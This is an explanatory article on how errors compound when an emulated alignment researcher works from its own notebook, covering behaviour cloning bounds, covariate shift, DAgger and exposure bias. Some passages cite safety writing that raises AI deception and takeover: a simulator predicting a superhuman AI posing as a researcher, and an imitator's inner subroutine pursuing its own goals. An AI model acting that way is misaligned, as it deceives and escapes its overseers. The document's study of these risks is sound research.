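# Compounding error when an emulated researcher works from its own notes

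## The emulated researcher, its notebook, and what counts as an error

An emulation of a researcher is an AI model trained or prompted to produce what one particular person, the original, would produce when working on a problem. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. After training on one scientist's papers and posts, such a model can write a passable next paragraph in that scientist's style. A full emulation must also pick the questions the original would pick, try the methods she would try, and drop them when she would.

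Training produces what machine learning calls a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action in each situation. For a researcher, the situation is roughly what is on her desk, and the action is the next thing she writes. The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded actions of a demonstrator. A model that predicts well enough can then act by repeatedly sampling an action from its own prediction and carrying it out. Compounding error can arise because each sampled action becomes part of the situation for the next one. An early departure from the demonstrator's behaviour may therefore cause later ones, and the total may grow faster than the number of steps.

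### Why people want one for alignment research

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has few experienced practitioners, and many of them think there isn't much time. A model that worked the way one of them does could run as thousands of copies, each faster than a person. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. An automated researcher need not resemble any person, and the arguments for making it do so are mostly about safety.

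Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat language models in general as predictors of text that the world might contain, and prompts as conditions on that prediction. The model infers which state of the world would most likely have produced the prompt, and continues the text accordingly. A request for the output of an advanced AI system may therefore return whatever a dangerous system would write. Their basic proposal is to ask instead for the most useful things that humans would write, with alignment research as the leading example.

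Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model trained to imitate humans is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes towards good imitation. Cohen and Hutter then rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour to pursue its own goals. Even if every rebuttal succeeds, the conclusion covers only catastrophe, so an emulation could be safe in their sense and still spend most of a year on a worthless line of proof.

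The purest form of the idea appears in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. The plan there uses a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward), about ten episodes, to make a capable model act exactly as a given alignment researcher would. The plan also requires the imitation to work out of distribution, in situations unlike those the model learned from. This is necessary because the point is to get work that the researcher has not yet done.

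Other projects train for quality instead of resemblance to a particular researcher. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model receives a short research proposal and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, acts as an expert critic and scores the plan. A score of 0 corresponds to a plan an uninformed outsider might write, 50 to one from a median alignment researcher, and 100 to one from a world-class researcher. The scale doesn't reward deciding as any particular person would. A model might well improve from 50 to 100 by becoming less like every researcher whose work it has read, but an emulation that changed in this way would become less accurate.

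### One long leap or many short steps

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth examined the simplest version of the plan, prompting a language model to write one of his own posts from the year 2050. He granted that the model should do at least as well as the researchers would have, perhaps sooner, and that it would be about as well aligned as the people it copied.

He objected that a post from 2050 is worth having only if it contains new ideas, and such a post lies far from any text in the training data. Extrapolating too well is worse, because a model that predicts that AI will have taken over the world by 2050 will also predict that a "Wentworth post" from that year was written by a superhuman AI posing as Wentworth. There may be a usable range between too little extrapolation and too much, but nobody knows how wide it is. He also doubted that a cleverer prompt would help,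 because a prompt selects among the texts that our world might produce and cannot move the researcher into a safer world where he could work undisturbed for decades. He still ranked the plan first among the simple ones, and advised anyone who had to use it to ask for near dates and to read the output before asking for more.

Hubinger and colleagues consider nearly the same request, for what will be on the Alignment Forum (a website for such research) in 2050, and they doubt that the models they tried were really predicting the future. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present even when told not to. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. They call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns models that are now several generations old. The underlying problem is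 more lasting, because a model trained only on text from the past has no obvious reason to treat a future date as anything but fiction.

A reply beneath Wentworth's post proposed another arrangement, in which the model simulates a researcher who repeatedly wakes on the same date in the outside world, with a written record of all his previous work but no memory of it. (More realistically, the date would advance with real time.) The reply argued that this limits the danger from a future AI to whatever might happen within the short interval that the model simulates. It also argued that the extrapolation becomes less severe, because the AI can occasionally query the real researcher to check that its predictions are still on track. Here and below, a query is one request for the real researcher to say what he or she would do in a situation that the emulation has reached. A separate difficulty is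 that a busy person can answer only so many queries.

Hubinger and colleagues express a similar hope in a footnote, that a model that robustly predicts one minute ahead can probably be iterated to predict much further. This depends mostly on the model being robust, since after the first minute it is predicting from its own predictions. The same is true of a simulated researcher working from a written record. The simulated date stays close to the training data, but the record moves further from it with each entry. On the two-hundredth waking, the date has hardly changed, but the researcher is reading 199 entries that no human wrote. It is not obvious that this departs less from the training data than simulating 2050 would.

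### The research loop

Suppose an original with forty papers and some three hundred posts to her name, all of them about how to specify what people want from an AI system. A laboratory trains an emulation of her and sets it a problem she never tackled: find a test that shows, from the internal activity of a language model, whether the model's answer matches what it has worked out internally. The emulation is to work on this for 200 sessions. One session goes like this:

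1. The emulation reads its notebook, which holds everything it wrote earlier and kept: drafts, experiment logs, summaries, conclusions.
2. It works on the problem. It may derive something, run code, or draft and discard.
3. It writes an entry and adds it to the notebook.
4. The session ends, and whatever did not reach the notebook is gone.

The next session starts again from the top. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during the run, so the model is the same in session 200 as in session 1. Everything learned during the run, rightly or wrongly, is in the notebook. The number of sessions in a run is its horizon, T, which here is 200.

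A little notation makes the later distinctions exact. Write O(e | n) for the probability that the original, handed notebook n, adds entry e, and M(e | n) for the probability that the emulation does. The run starts from n₀, a notebook with nothing in it but the statement of the problem. The emulation draws a first entry e₁ according to M(· | n₀), and the notebook becomes n₁ = n₀ + e₁. It draws e₂ according to M(· | n₁), and so on. The probability of a complete run is therefore a product of 200 factors:

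M(e₁ | n₀) × M(e₂ | n₁) × … × M(e₂₀₀ | n₁₉₉)

A run of the original has the same form, with O in place of M. M is trained to approximate O on notebooks that the original had, but the run then uses M on notebooks that M itself produced. Theorists of imitation learning have bounded how much error this can add as T grows.

Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. They argue that to trust such reasoning, we have to know which reasoner the model is predicting at each pass. The laboratory's run needs the model to predict the original researcher in all 200 sessions. The run would be no use if, from session 60 on, the model predicted a generic machine-learning researcher or the typical research log of an AI system.

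### The records that the training would need

To clone this behaviour directly, a trainer would want pairs, each consisting of the notebook as it stood in the morning and what the original researcher had added by the evening. The forty papers contain no such pairs. A paper omits the wrong turns, changes the order of the work, and is written for strangers rather than for the author to read the next morning. A year of dated notes, with one entry per working day, would yield more than two hundred pairs, though all from one or two projects. Records of a researcher continuing from her own private notes are rare, while published papers are plentiful.

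Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model as learning to predict what a set of "cameras" shows, where a camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text in a training set. Information reaches the model only through these cameras. For the sake of argument, they assume cameras as extensive as anyone could want, including one pointed at an alignment researcher's desk, though most real desks have no such camera.

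The model can still infer part of what happened off camera. Hubinger and colleagues note that if one conditions on a researcher starting a project and asks for the outcome a year later, the model has to predict the researcher's hidden state over that year. The quality of the inference depends on how much information the model has about the person. In their example, a model is told that Evan Hubinger, the first author, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information about him, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a better-informed model would infer another cause, perhaps an earthquake.

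The emulation in the running example is likely to make the less informed kind of guess where the work is hardest. The original researcher's papers show what she does with an idea that succeeds, but very little about how long she persists with a failing one or what she tries next. Where the evidence about her runs out, the model has to fall back on what researchers in general publish about how they work. Even a complete diary would leave a gap, because it would show how she continues from her notes and memory together, while the emulation has only the notes.

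### Three things that people call an error

At session 90 somebody at the laboratory opens the notebook and decides that the run has gone wrong. That could mean three different things.

The notebook may contain a false statement about the world or about mathematics. Whether a statement is false depends on the facts, not on the original researcher.

A session may have produced an unfaithful entry, meaning one the original would not have written from the same notebook. In the notation above, M produced an e for which O(e | n) is close to zero. Here the original is someone reading the notebook for the first time, as in the written-record proposal, not someone who lived through the preceding weeks.

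Or the session may have started from a foreign notebook, one that the original researcher would never have had at that stage. The foreignness is in what the session reads, so it is present before the session writes anything.

Each kind of error can occur without the other two. At session 9 the emulation finds that a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity) picks out insincere answers in three small models, and it writes, falsely, that the probe will work on models of any size. The researcher being emulated often generalises from three cases in her posts, and she would have written the same sentence from the same ordinary notebook, so the session emulates her accurately.

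At session 31, again working from an ordinary notebook, the emulation forecasts that the next planned experiment will fail, and cancels it. The forecast is correct, but the original would have run the experiment. There is some evidence that this could happen. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a system that outperforms human experts at predicting which research ideas will work out, without running any experiments, and that resists human biases such as recency. The paper does not rule out that the system relies on spurious features. If the result holds, though, a language model may have better judgement about experiments than the person it is supposed to emulate, and using that judgement makes it unfaithful. If the original overrates whatever she read last week, a faithful emulation should overrate it too. A laboratory could reasonably prefer the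 better forecast, but it would then want a good researcher rather than an emulation of the original.

Suppose that the cancelled experiment would have failed in an instructive way, and that the original would have changed course on seeing the result. The emulation never sees that result, so by session 90 the notebook holds some sixty entries on an approach that the original would have left long before. When the laboratory gives her this notebook and asks for the next entry, she writes the same true and careful paragraph that the emulation wrote. The statement holds and the entry is faithful, but the notebook is foreign. Something other than the emulation could also make the notebook foreign, such as a technician pasting another project's log into the file before session 50.

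The three can be separated within a session, but they are not independent over a whole run. If every entry were drawn from exactly the original's probabilities and nobody tampered with the file, the notebooks would also follow her distribution, because the product of factors for M would equal the product for O. A foreign notebook therefore always has a cause, but that cause may be a single entry from sixty sessions earlier, which an inspection of session 90 alone will not find.

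They also call for different checks. Any competent person with the equipment can test whether the probe works on larger models. Only the original can say what she would have written at session 31, so checking that requires querying her. She can only offer an opinion on whether she would ever have had the notebook of session 90, because she never did the ninety days of work behind it.

Even in very simple cases, text can resemble a real document and still be false. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, then continued with a general introduction that contained none. Each continuation is a plausible prediction of what a document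 with that heading would look like, but the second, which resembles a report's opening page, makes a false claim about its own contents.

### Two runs of the original would differ

The original could write different entries from the same notebook, so "would have written", the phrase used in the comparison so far, does not refer to a single entry. If she were given the notebook on two different Mondays, with no memory of the first, she would write two different entries, perhaps because she had slept badly or a colleague had mentioned a theorem over lunch. The experiments vary as well, since training a network twice from different random starting points gives different measurements. Hubinger and colleagues observe that human behaviour is not well defined without an environment, and that what people write depends heavily on theirs. The notebook fixes only part of the environment, which is why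 O(e | n) is a probability.

Small differences at the start can lead to very different notebooks. Suppose the original researcher, faced with the problem of the insincere model, would begin with theory in 60 per cent of runs, begin with experiments in 30 per cent, and decide in the other 10 per cent that the question was badly posed and rewrite it. After 200 sessions, the notebooks from these three kinds of run would overlap very little. An emulation that starts with experiments has made no error, even though she would more probably have started another way. The distance between its notebook and any single one of hers is therefore a poor measure of error.

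We have to compare distributions of runs. Suppose that over many runs the emulation begins with theory 95 per cent of the time and with experiments 5 per cent, and never rewrites the question. The researcher could have produced any one of these runs, but their distribution is still wrong. The total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, is 0.35 here, because the emulation begins with theory 95 per cent of the time and she does so 60 per cent of the time. The laboratory has lost the one run in ten in which she would have seen that the question was a bad one.

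The same comparison needs a coarser description for whole notebooks. Any exact text of 200 entries has a tiny probability under both O and M, so taken literally, every notebook is one the original would never have had. Before calling a notebook foreign, we have to decide which features matter, and people can reasonably disagree about these. They might include which approach the researcher follows, what it treats as settled, and what it has given up on.

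An emulation that always writes its most likely entry still has this problem. Suppose the original researcher has a 1-in-50 chance of abandoning her current approach in each session. The most likely entry is then always one that carries on, so no single entry in the emulation's notebook looks out of character. But the emulation persists through all 200 sessions, which she would do with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent. Always choosing the most likely continuation can also cause cruder failures. Hubinger and colleagues report that an older model without fine-tuning produced a lot of repetition and memorised text when set to choose the most probable next word every time.

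None of this can serve directly as a test, because the original researcher cannot produce the runs needed for comparison. If an emulation never rewrites the question in 20 runs, that is weak evidence against it, since a perfect emulation would do the same about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To match those 20 runs, the original would need 4,000 sessions, or some sixteen years of working days, and she would have to forget each run before starting the next. A laboratory can instead show her a few notebooks, ask her for the next entry in each, and ask again some months later. The emulation can then be judged against how often she agrees with herself. If her two answers match in seven cases out of ten, an emulation that matches her first answer equally often has not differed from her, on those notebooks, in a way that can be distinguished from her own variation.

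## Covariate shift: how departures grow with the number of sessions

Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it meets when it acts. In the research loop, it is the difference between the original researcher's notebooks and the emulation's own. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives two reasons why a policy first departs from its demonstrator. The network may lack the capacity to reproduce the demonstrator's decisions, and the demonstrations may be imperfect. The departure puts the policy in a less familiar situation, where its predictions are less accurate and another departure is more likely. The usual example is a self-driving car that drifts slowly towards the edge of the road, where the human drivers in its training data never went.

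### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Applied to the research loop, their result needs these assumptions:

- The run has a fixed number of sessions, T.
- Each session has a cost between 0 and 1, which depends on the notebook and the entry. It might be 1 for a session that is off course and 0 for any other.
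- The original is deterministic, so she always writes the same entry from the same notebook.
- On the notebooks that she would have in her own runs on this problem, the emulation writes a different entry in a fraction ε of sessions, on average. (The letter e already stands for an entry.)

The emulation's expected total cost then exceeds hers by at most εT².

To see why, run the original and the emulation side by side from the same starting notebook, with the same luck in every experiment. As long as their entries agree they share a notebook, and it is one that she would have. The chance that they part in session t is therefore at most εₜ, the rate of disagreement on her notebooks at that session. After they part we know nothing about how the emulation behaves, so we assume the worst, a cost of 1 in that session and in every later one. The extra cost is at most

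ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1

The εₜ add up to εT because ε is their average, and no multiplier exceeds T, so the sum is at most εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to depart, and the other from the number of sessions that a single departure can spoil. If the error rate is the same in every session, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound.

This worst case can occur. A lecture by Sokolov (2018), *Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example with only three situations that translates easily into research. Take T = 200 and ε = 0.001. The original researcher starts every run with approach A and stays with it. She would switch to A at once if she found a notebook committed to approach B, but this never happens in her own runs. The emulation chooses B in session 1 with probability εT = 0.2, then continues with whichever approach the notebook follows. On her notebooks it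 can differ from her only in session 1, so its average error rate is 0.2/200 = 0.001. When it works from its own notebooks, it has a 0.8 probability of getting every session right and a 0.2 probability of getting all 200 wrong. The expected number of wrong sessions is therefore 40, which equals εT².

Behaviour cloning could produce this emulation because none of its training records show what she does with a notebook on approach B. The example only works when ε is at most 1/T, since εT is a probability. For larger ε, the bound is of little use anyway. With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound is 400 sessions and its halved form is 201, but the run has only 200.

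### When a run can get back on course

A small model is more informative at these values. Suppose that the emulation in the running example has a 0.01 probability of leaving the original's course in each session and never gets back. The chance that it is still on course after session t is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of off-course sessions in 200 is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ, or about 114. If it instead has a 20 per cent chance of returning after each off-course session, the expected number is about 9. Nobody has measured either rate for an emulated researcher.

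| Sessions in the run | Off course, no return | Off course, 1% chance of return | Off course, 20% chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 37 | 29 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 114 | 76 | 9.3 |

With no chance of return, going from 20 sessions to 40 multiplies the loss by 3.7, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. Growth slows in longer runs because a run cannot lose more sessions than it has. With a 20 per cent chance of return, going from 100 sessions to 200 roughly doubles the loss. The middle column follows an older example in Sokolov's lecture, in which a program labels a sequence whose correct labels are all the same. The program copies its previous label 99 times in 100 and flips it otherwise, so after one mistake its labels stay wrong until it makes another.

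Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put this into a theorem. Let Q(n, e) be the expected cost from here to the end of the run if entry e goes into notebook n and the original writes everything afterwards. Let Q(n, O) be the expected cost if she writes this entry too. Now take u to be the smallest number for which

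Q(n, e) − Q(n, O) ≤ u

for every notebook n that the emulation can reach, at any session, and every entry e. A problem is recoverable when u is small, meaning that a single wrong entry costs little if the original takes over afterwards. If she gets back on course with probability 0.2 per session, an excursion lasts five sessions on average and u is about 5. If she can't get back at all, u can be as large as T.

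The theorem bounds the extra cost by uTε′, where ε′ is the rate at which the emulation disagrees with her on the notebooks that the emulation itself produces. The proof compares runs in which the emulation writes the first k entries and she writes the rest, for k from 0 to 200. Increasing k by one changes who writes a single entry, which raises the cost by at most u, and only if the two disagree on that entry. The probability of disagreement averages ε′ across the entries, so the 200 changes add at most uTε′. With u = 5 and ε′ = 0.01, the bound is 10 sessions, close to the 9.3 in the table.

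Behaviour cloning makes ε small, but the linear bound depends on ε′, and the two can differ greatly. In the example with approaches A and B, the original would switch back immediately, so u is only 1. The emulation still loses 40 sessions on average, because ε′ is 0.2 while ε is 0.001. Recoverability is a property of the original and the problem. Whether the emulation can also recover depends on whether it learned how she does it, and papers that omit the wrong turns contain few recoveries to learn from. (DAgger, which has the original label situations that the learner reached, is a way to reduce ε′ directly.)

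Even the condition on u is hard to meet. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes corrections for covariate shift that rely on recoverability within one step, and acknowledges that this is often a very strong requirement. The corrections also need a bounded density ratio, meaning that no situation can be vastly more common in the learner's runs than in the demonstrator's. A notebook on approach B violates this condition because it never occurs in the original's runs.

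### Which research is recoverable

The value of u depends on how the cost is defined. Ross and colleagues note that u is at most 1 if the cost is disagreement with the expert, because an expert who takes over never disagrees with herself. A laboratory that only counted unfaithful entries would therefore find every problem recoverable. If it counted sessions that start from a foreign notebook, u might be close to T, since the notebook can stay foreign however well the original researcher works on it. Most laboratories would care about the number of sessions that contribute nothing to a sound result.

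By that measure, a researcher recovers well from errors in mathematics with checkable proofs. Suppose the emulation writes a false lemma in session 12. If the original researcher then takes over and tries to prove it in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, she will fail and lose perhaps two or three sessions. The program can't check whether the lemma was worth proving, so a badly chosen theorem may still waste far more sessions than a badly proved one.

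Experiments that someone can rerun are similar. In session 9 the emulation claimed that the probe works on models of any size, and testing this on a larger model takes a session or two. But the definition of u assumes that the original takes over immediately, and the emulation might not run the test until session 70. The problem would be just as recoverable, but sixty sessions of work would by then depend on the claim. An experiment that uses up the whole computing budget is also hard to recover from, even if the method is repeatable.

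Conceptual work with few outside checks is the worst case. Suppose the emulation decides in session 5 that "what the model has worked out internally" means whatever a certain kind of classifier can extract from its activity. No measurement can contradict a definition, and every later experiment would use this one. If the original researcher took over in session 6 and read the notebook for the first time, she might see the problem and discard the definition. She might also find it reasonable and keep it, in which case her taking over would recover nothing and u would be near T. A counterexample or contradiction sometimes settles a conceptual question, but nobody can plan when one will be found. None of these estimates of u comes from a measurement, and a single project usually mixes all three kinds of work.

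### Adding up divergence over a whole run

The proof assumes that the original researcher is deterministic, which no real researcher is. If she gives the same answer to the same notebook only 70 per cent of the time, even a perfect emulation will disagree with her about 30 per cent of the time, and the bound would put its extra cost at up to 0.3 × T². We can repair the proof by replacing disagreement with the total variation distance between O and M in each session, which is zero for a perfect emulation. But another measure describes much better how small differences combine.

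The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from O to M is the average of log(O/M) over outcomes drawn from O. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Whole runs have probabilities that are products of T factors. The logarithm of a ratio of two such products is a sum of T terms, and taking the average under O gives the chain rule:

KL(runs of O ‖ runs of M) = Σₜ E[ KL( O(· | nₜ₋₁) ‖ M(· | nₜ₋₁) ) ]

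Here t goes from 1 to T, and E is the average over notebooks nₜ₋₁ from the original's own runs. The right-hand side does not include the notebooks that the emulation produces. The emulation's behaviour on approach B does not enter the sum, however bad it is, because the sum already accounts for how likely the emulation is to leave her path.

If the divergence averages 0.001 nats a session, then 200 sessions give 0.2 nats. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which here is √0.1, or about 0.32. So the probability of any outcome, such as the run solving the problem, differs between the original and the emulation by at most 0.32. Adding up total variation session by session would give no useful bound here, because a session with 0.001 nats may have a total variation distance of about 0.022, and 200 of these add up to 4.5,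 when the distance can never exceed 1. The chain rule gives a tighter bound because it accounts for many small, unrelated deviations partly canceling.

An emulation that treats an even choice between two experiments as 52 to 48 uses up about 0.001 nats, the whole allowance for an entry, in one decision. If an entry has 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time), the allowance is a millionth of a nat per token. At 0.001 nats per token, the whole run would diverge by 200 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would give no information. Most of that divergence might be in the wording, which matters little. The divergence between coarser descriptions of a run, such as which approach it followed, is never greater than the divergence between the full texts, but nobody knows how much smaller it is for a research notebook.

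### If the model class contains the original

Language models normally train on the logarithmic loss, which is −log M(e | n) for each entry the original wrote. On average, this loss equals her own unpredictability plus the KL divergence from her to the model. Training doesn't affect her unpredictability, so minimising the loss over complete runs minimises the sum in the chain rule.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) used this connection to show that the quadratic penalty can disappear. Their result concerns the model class, the set of all policies that training could return. The class is realizable, or well-specified, if it contains the expert's own policy, and misspecified if it doesn't. The realizable case has a short statement, which appears in Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Train on N complete runs of the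 expert and take the policy in the class that makes those runs most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(number of policies in the class / δ) / N

The squared Hellinger distance measures how far apart two distributions of whole runs are, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they never overlap. The horizon T does not appear in the bound.

For a class of a million policies, 1,000 complete runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.034. If each run is scored from 0 to 1 by any standard, the emulation's expected score would be at most 0.034 below the original researcher's if she were deterministic. When the score is the fraction of 200 sessions that are good, the difference is at most about 7 sessions. This loss grows linearly with the number of sessions instead of quadratically.

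If the original researcher's choices are stochastic, a separate result applies, and its guarantee is weaker. The bound on the shortfall is the square root of the same quantity, about 0.18, and reducing it to 0.034 would take about 30,000 runs. A deterministic expert is easier to copy because one record of what she does in a situation rules out every policy that does anything else there. If a researcher starts with theory in 60 per cent of runs, the learner has to estimate that frequency, and such estimates improve slowly. Tighter bounds are available when the score varies little from run to run, but research scores probably vary a lot.

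This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's example, because they take the error rate ε as given and ask how much loss it can cause, while Foster and colleagues ask what error rate remains after training on a certain number of complete runs. After 1,000 runs that all began with approach A, a policy that chose B one time in five would have assigned those records an extremely low probability, so log-loss training would have rejected it in favour of the original's policy.

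Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy class, letting the learner query the expert during its own runs does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Such queries may still help a great deal on a particular problem, and the result depends on clean records. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that sees only a corrupted version of the expert's policy. Offline imitation can still succeed in that setting, but its dependence on the horizon becomes exponential, while online imitation has at worst a polynomial dependence. Published papers are also an altered record of how a researcher worked, but the alterations come from an author's tidying and may not resemble the noise in those theorems.

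The laboratory's difficulty is that N may be very small, because the original might have records of only two or three projects that come close to a complete run. A large neural network also has far more than a million possible settings, so the logarithm in the bound is much bigger than in the illustration. Still, the theorem shows that, in principle, a long horizon does not by itself make imitation fail.

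### If it does not

Error amplification returns when the policy class does not contain the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which some policy in the class is within squared Hellinger distance ε² of the expert over whole runs, but training by next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss selects a policy whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to ε²T until it reaches a constant. Here ε measures the distance to the best available policy, not the error rate used earlier.

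An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in one run in a thousand the original takes an unusual path, on which each of her entries is almost certain. Suppose also that training can produce only two policies, both imperfect. The brittle policy copies her exactly in ordinary runs, but on the unusual path it gives each of her entries a probability of only 1 in 20. The skewed policy handles the unusual path correctly, but in every ordinary session, where she is equally likely to choose either of two experiments, it gives them probabilities of 53.5% and 46.5%.

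Over 200 sessions, the brittle policy is wrong in only one run in a thousand, so its total variation distance from her is about 0.001. The skewed policy's distance is about 0.38, because its preference affects every run. But the skewed policy has the lower logarithmic loss, at about 0.5 nats. The brittle policy's loss is about 0.001 × 200 × log 20, or 0.6 nats, because on the rare path it repeatedly gives her actions low probability. Training therefore favors the skewed policy. The same would be true in a longer run, even though the skewed policy's distance would keep growing while the brittle policy's stayed at 0.001.

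Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this. The records contain enough information to do so. They describe an estimator that compares policies with each other on entire runs, with a bounded penalty for surprises. Its error relative to the best policy in the class does not grow with the horizon, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also prove that any method that adds up losses step by step, including some online methods, can do worse than the best available policy by a factor proportional to T. They point out a large caveat to this theorem, which is that the best policy in its construction is only 2 to the power −T away from the expert, so for T = 200 even 200 times that distance is negligible. The result for the logarithmic loss has no such restriction.

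Experiments have found a similar pattern, though not with researchers. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies by imitation on tasks where the learner cannot observe the full state, and varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. As the horizon grew, performance fell markedly with behaviour cloning and less with DAgger. Earlier experiments with well-specified behaviour cloning on similar tasks had found that the horizon made little difference. *To Distill or Decide?* concludes that misspecification, more than a shortage of samples, may be the fundamental source of the problem.

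An emulation of a researcher is probably misspecified. A finite network has to approximate whatever produces her decisions, and nobody can check whether any setting of its weights would match it exactly. The notebook may also grow longer than the model can read at once. Her next entry might then depend on a remark from session 3 that the model no longer sees, much as in the tasks with a partly hidden state. Nobody knows how far the best available policy is from her, so the size of the amplification is also unknown.

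### How well the theory fits a notebook

The premise about state fits best. Rohatgi and colleagues treat text generation as a decision problem in which the state is all of the text so far and each action adds to it. A notebook that only grows has exactly this form, with entries in place of tokens. The fit gets worse if the emulation deletes or summarises old entries, because the notebook then no longer determines the history of the run. The original and the emulation must also work under the same conditions. If the original would have shown a draft to a colleague and the emulation has no colleague, the two can diverge even if M equals O on every notebook.

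All of these guarantees depend on error rates, or on complete runs, for the task that the emulation will perform. The more serious obstacle is that the laboratory has set the emulation a problem that the original never tackled. The shift is therefore present in the first session, before the emulation has written anything, and a short horizon doesn't help with the error it causes. An error rate of 0.01 on her old problems could be 0.1 on this one. In the earlier illustration, with the same 20 per cent chance of return, that change raises the number of sessions off course from about 9 to about 66.

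The laboratory could try to measure the new error rate by having her work on the problem for a while and comparing entries. Even if she were deterministic and the sessions were independent, the laboratory would need about 300 comparisons with no disagreements to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.01. By then she would have done more sessions than the planned run contains.

Research has no agreed cost function, but Ross and colleagues' bounds apply to any cost between 0 and 1 per session, even one that the learner never observes. For a notebook that only grows, the largest possible shortfall over all ways of scoring a run from 0 to 1 equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs. A laboratory can therefore use the bound of 0.32 without deciding what good research is. To use recoverability, however, it has to decide what counts as a loss, because the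 value of u depends on that choice.

The limit on the score is harder to accept. One run in a hundred may be worth more than the other ninety-nine together, and a scale from 0 to 1 that leaves room for such a run puts all ordinary progress in a tiny interval near zero. The original would rewrite the question in 10 per cent of runs. An emulation that did so in only 1 per cent, but otherwise matched her perfectly, would diverge from her by about 0.14 nats over the whole run. It would stay well within the 0.2 nats that looked strict when spread over 200 sessions, yet miss nine out of ten of the runs that rewrite the question.

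## Exposure bias: whether mistakes in the notebook produce more mistakes

The bounds on behaviour cloning are worst-case bounds because they use no information about how an emulation behaves after it does something the original would not have done. Experiments can provide some of that information for language models. Since 2015, people who build text generators have disagreed about whether a model makes more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones.

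A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it largely generated itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. It is the same covariate shift that the emulated researcher faces, with words in place of notebook entries. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) makes this connection exact by showing that the standard way of training a language model is behaviour cloning with a particular loss.

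### How large the effect is in generated text

Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues gave exposure bias its usual definition in 2015, and proposed using reinforcement learning so that models encounter their own mistakes during training and learn to correct them. The same year, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces a growing share of the human-written words in the training text with the model's own predictions. Many other methods followed, but most language models continued to train on human text alone.

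In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that hardly anyone had measured the problem all these methods were meant to solve. They trained a model on Wikipedia, gave it either the opening of a real article or an opening it had generated, and scored the next 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the real openings should have led to much better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the opening. On automatic measures, the advantage was about 1 per cent and did not clearly grow as the opening lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters saw a difference of about 1 per cent in quality and 3 per cent in consistency with the preceding text. Even when the opening was a real text with its words in random order, the model soon returned to reasonable prose, an ability He and colleagues call self-recovery.

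They also note that a model that ignored all preceding text would pass their test perfectly. This is a serious limitation for a research loop, because an emulation could read a false claim in its notebook and write a fluent paragraph that assumes the claim is true, and this would count as a recovery under the test.

Arora and colleagues used a different measure and reached a different conclusion, that GPT-2 does worse when continuing its own text than when continuing human text. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and let it continue up to 512. A second GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the human author. At each token they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, then compared the total with what they would expect if the model did no worse on its own text than on human text. The total was 39 per cent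 higher than expected with ordinary sampling, 61 per cent higher when the model always chose the most probable token, and 70 per cent higher with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence. In one example, GPT-2 kept repeating a sentence about a broken naval blockade.

The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which is why Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as near-quadratic. But the total was only 1.7 times the no-accumulation level, which is much closer to linear growth than to the worst case of 512 times that level at 512 tokens. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the study by He and colleagues looked at openings of up to about 100 words and used measures that penalise rare, badly wrong predictions less heavily than the KL divergence does.

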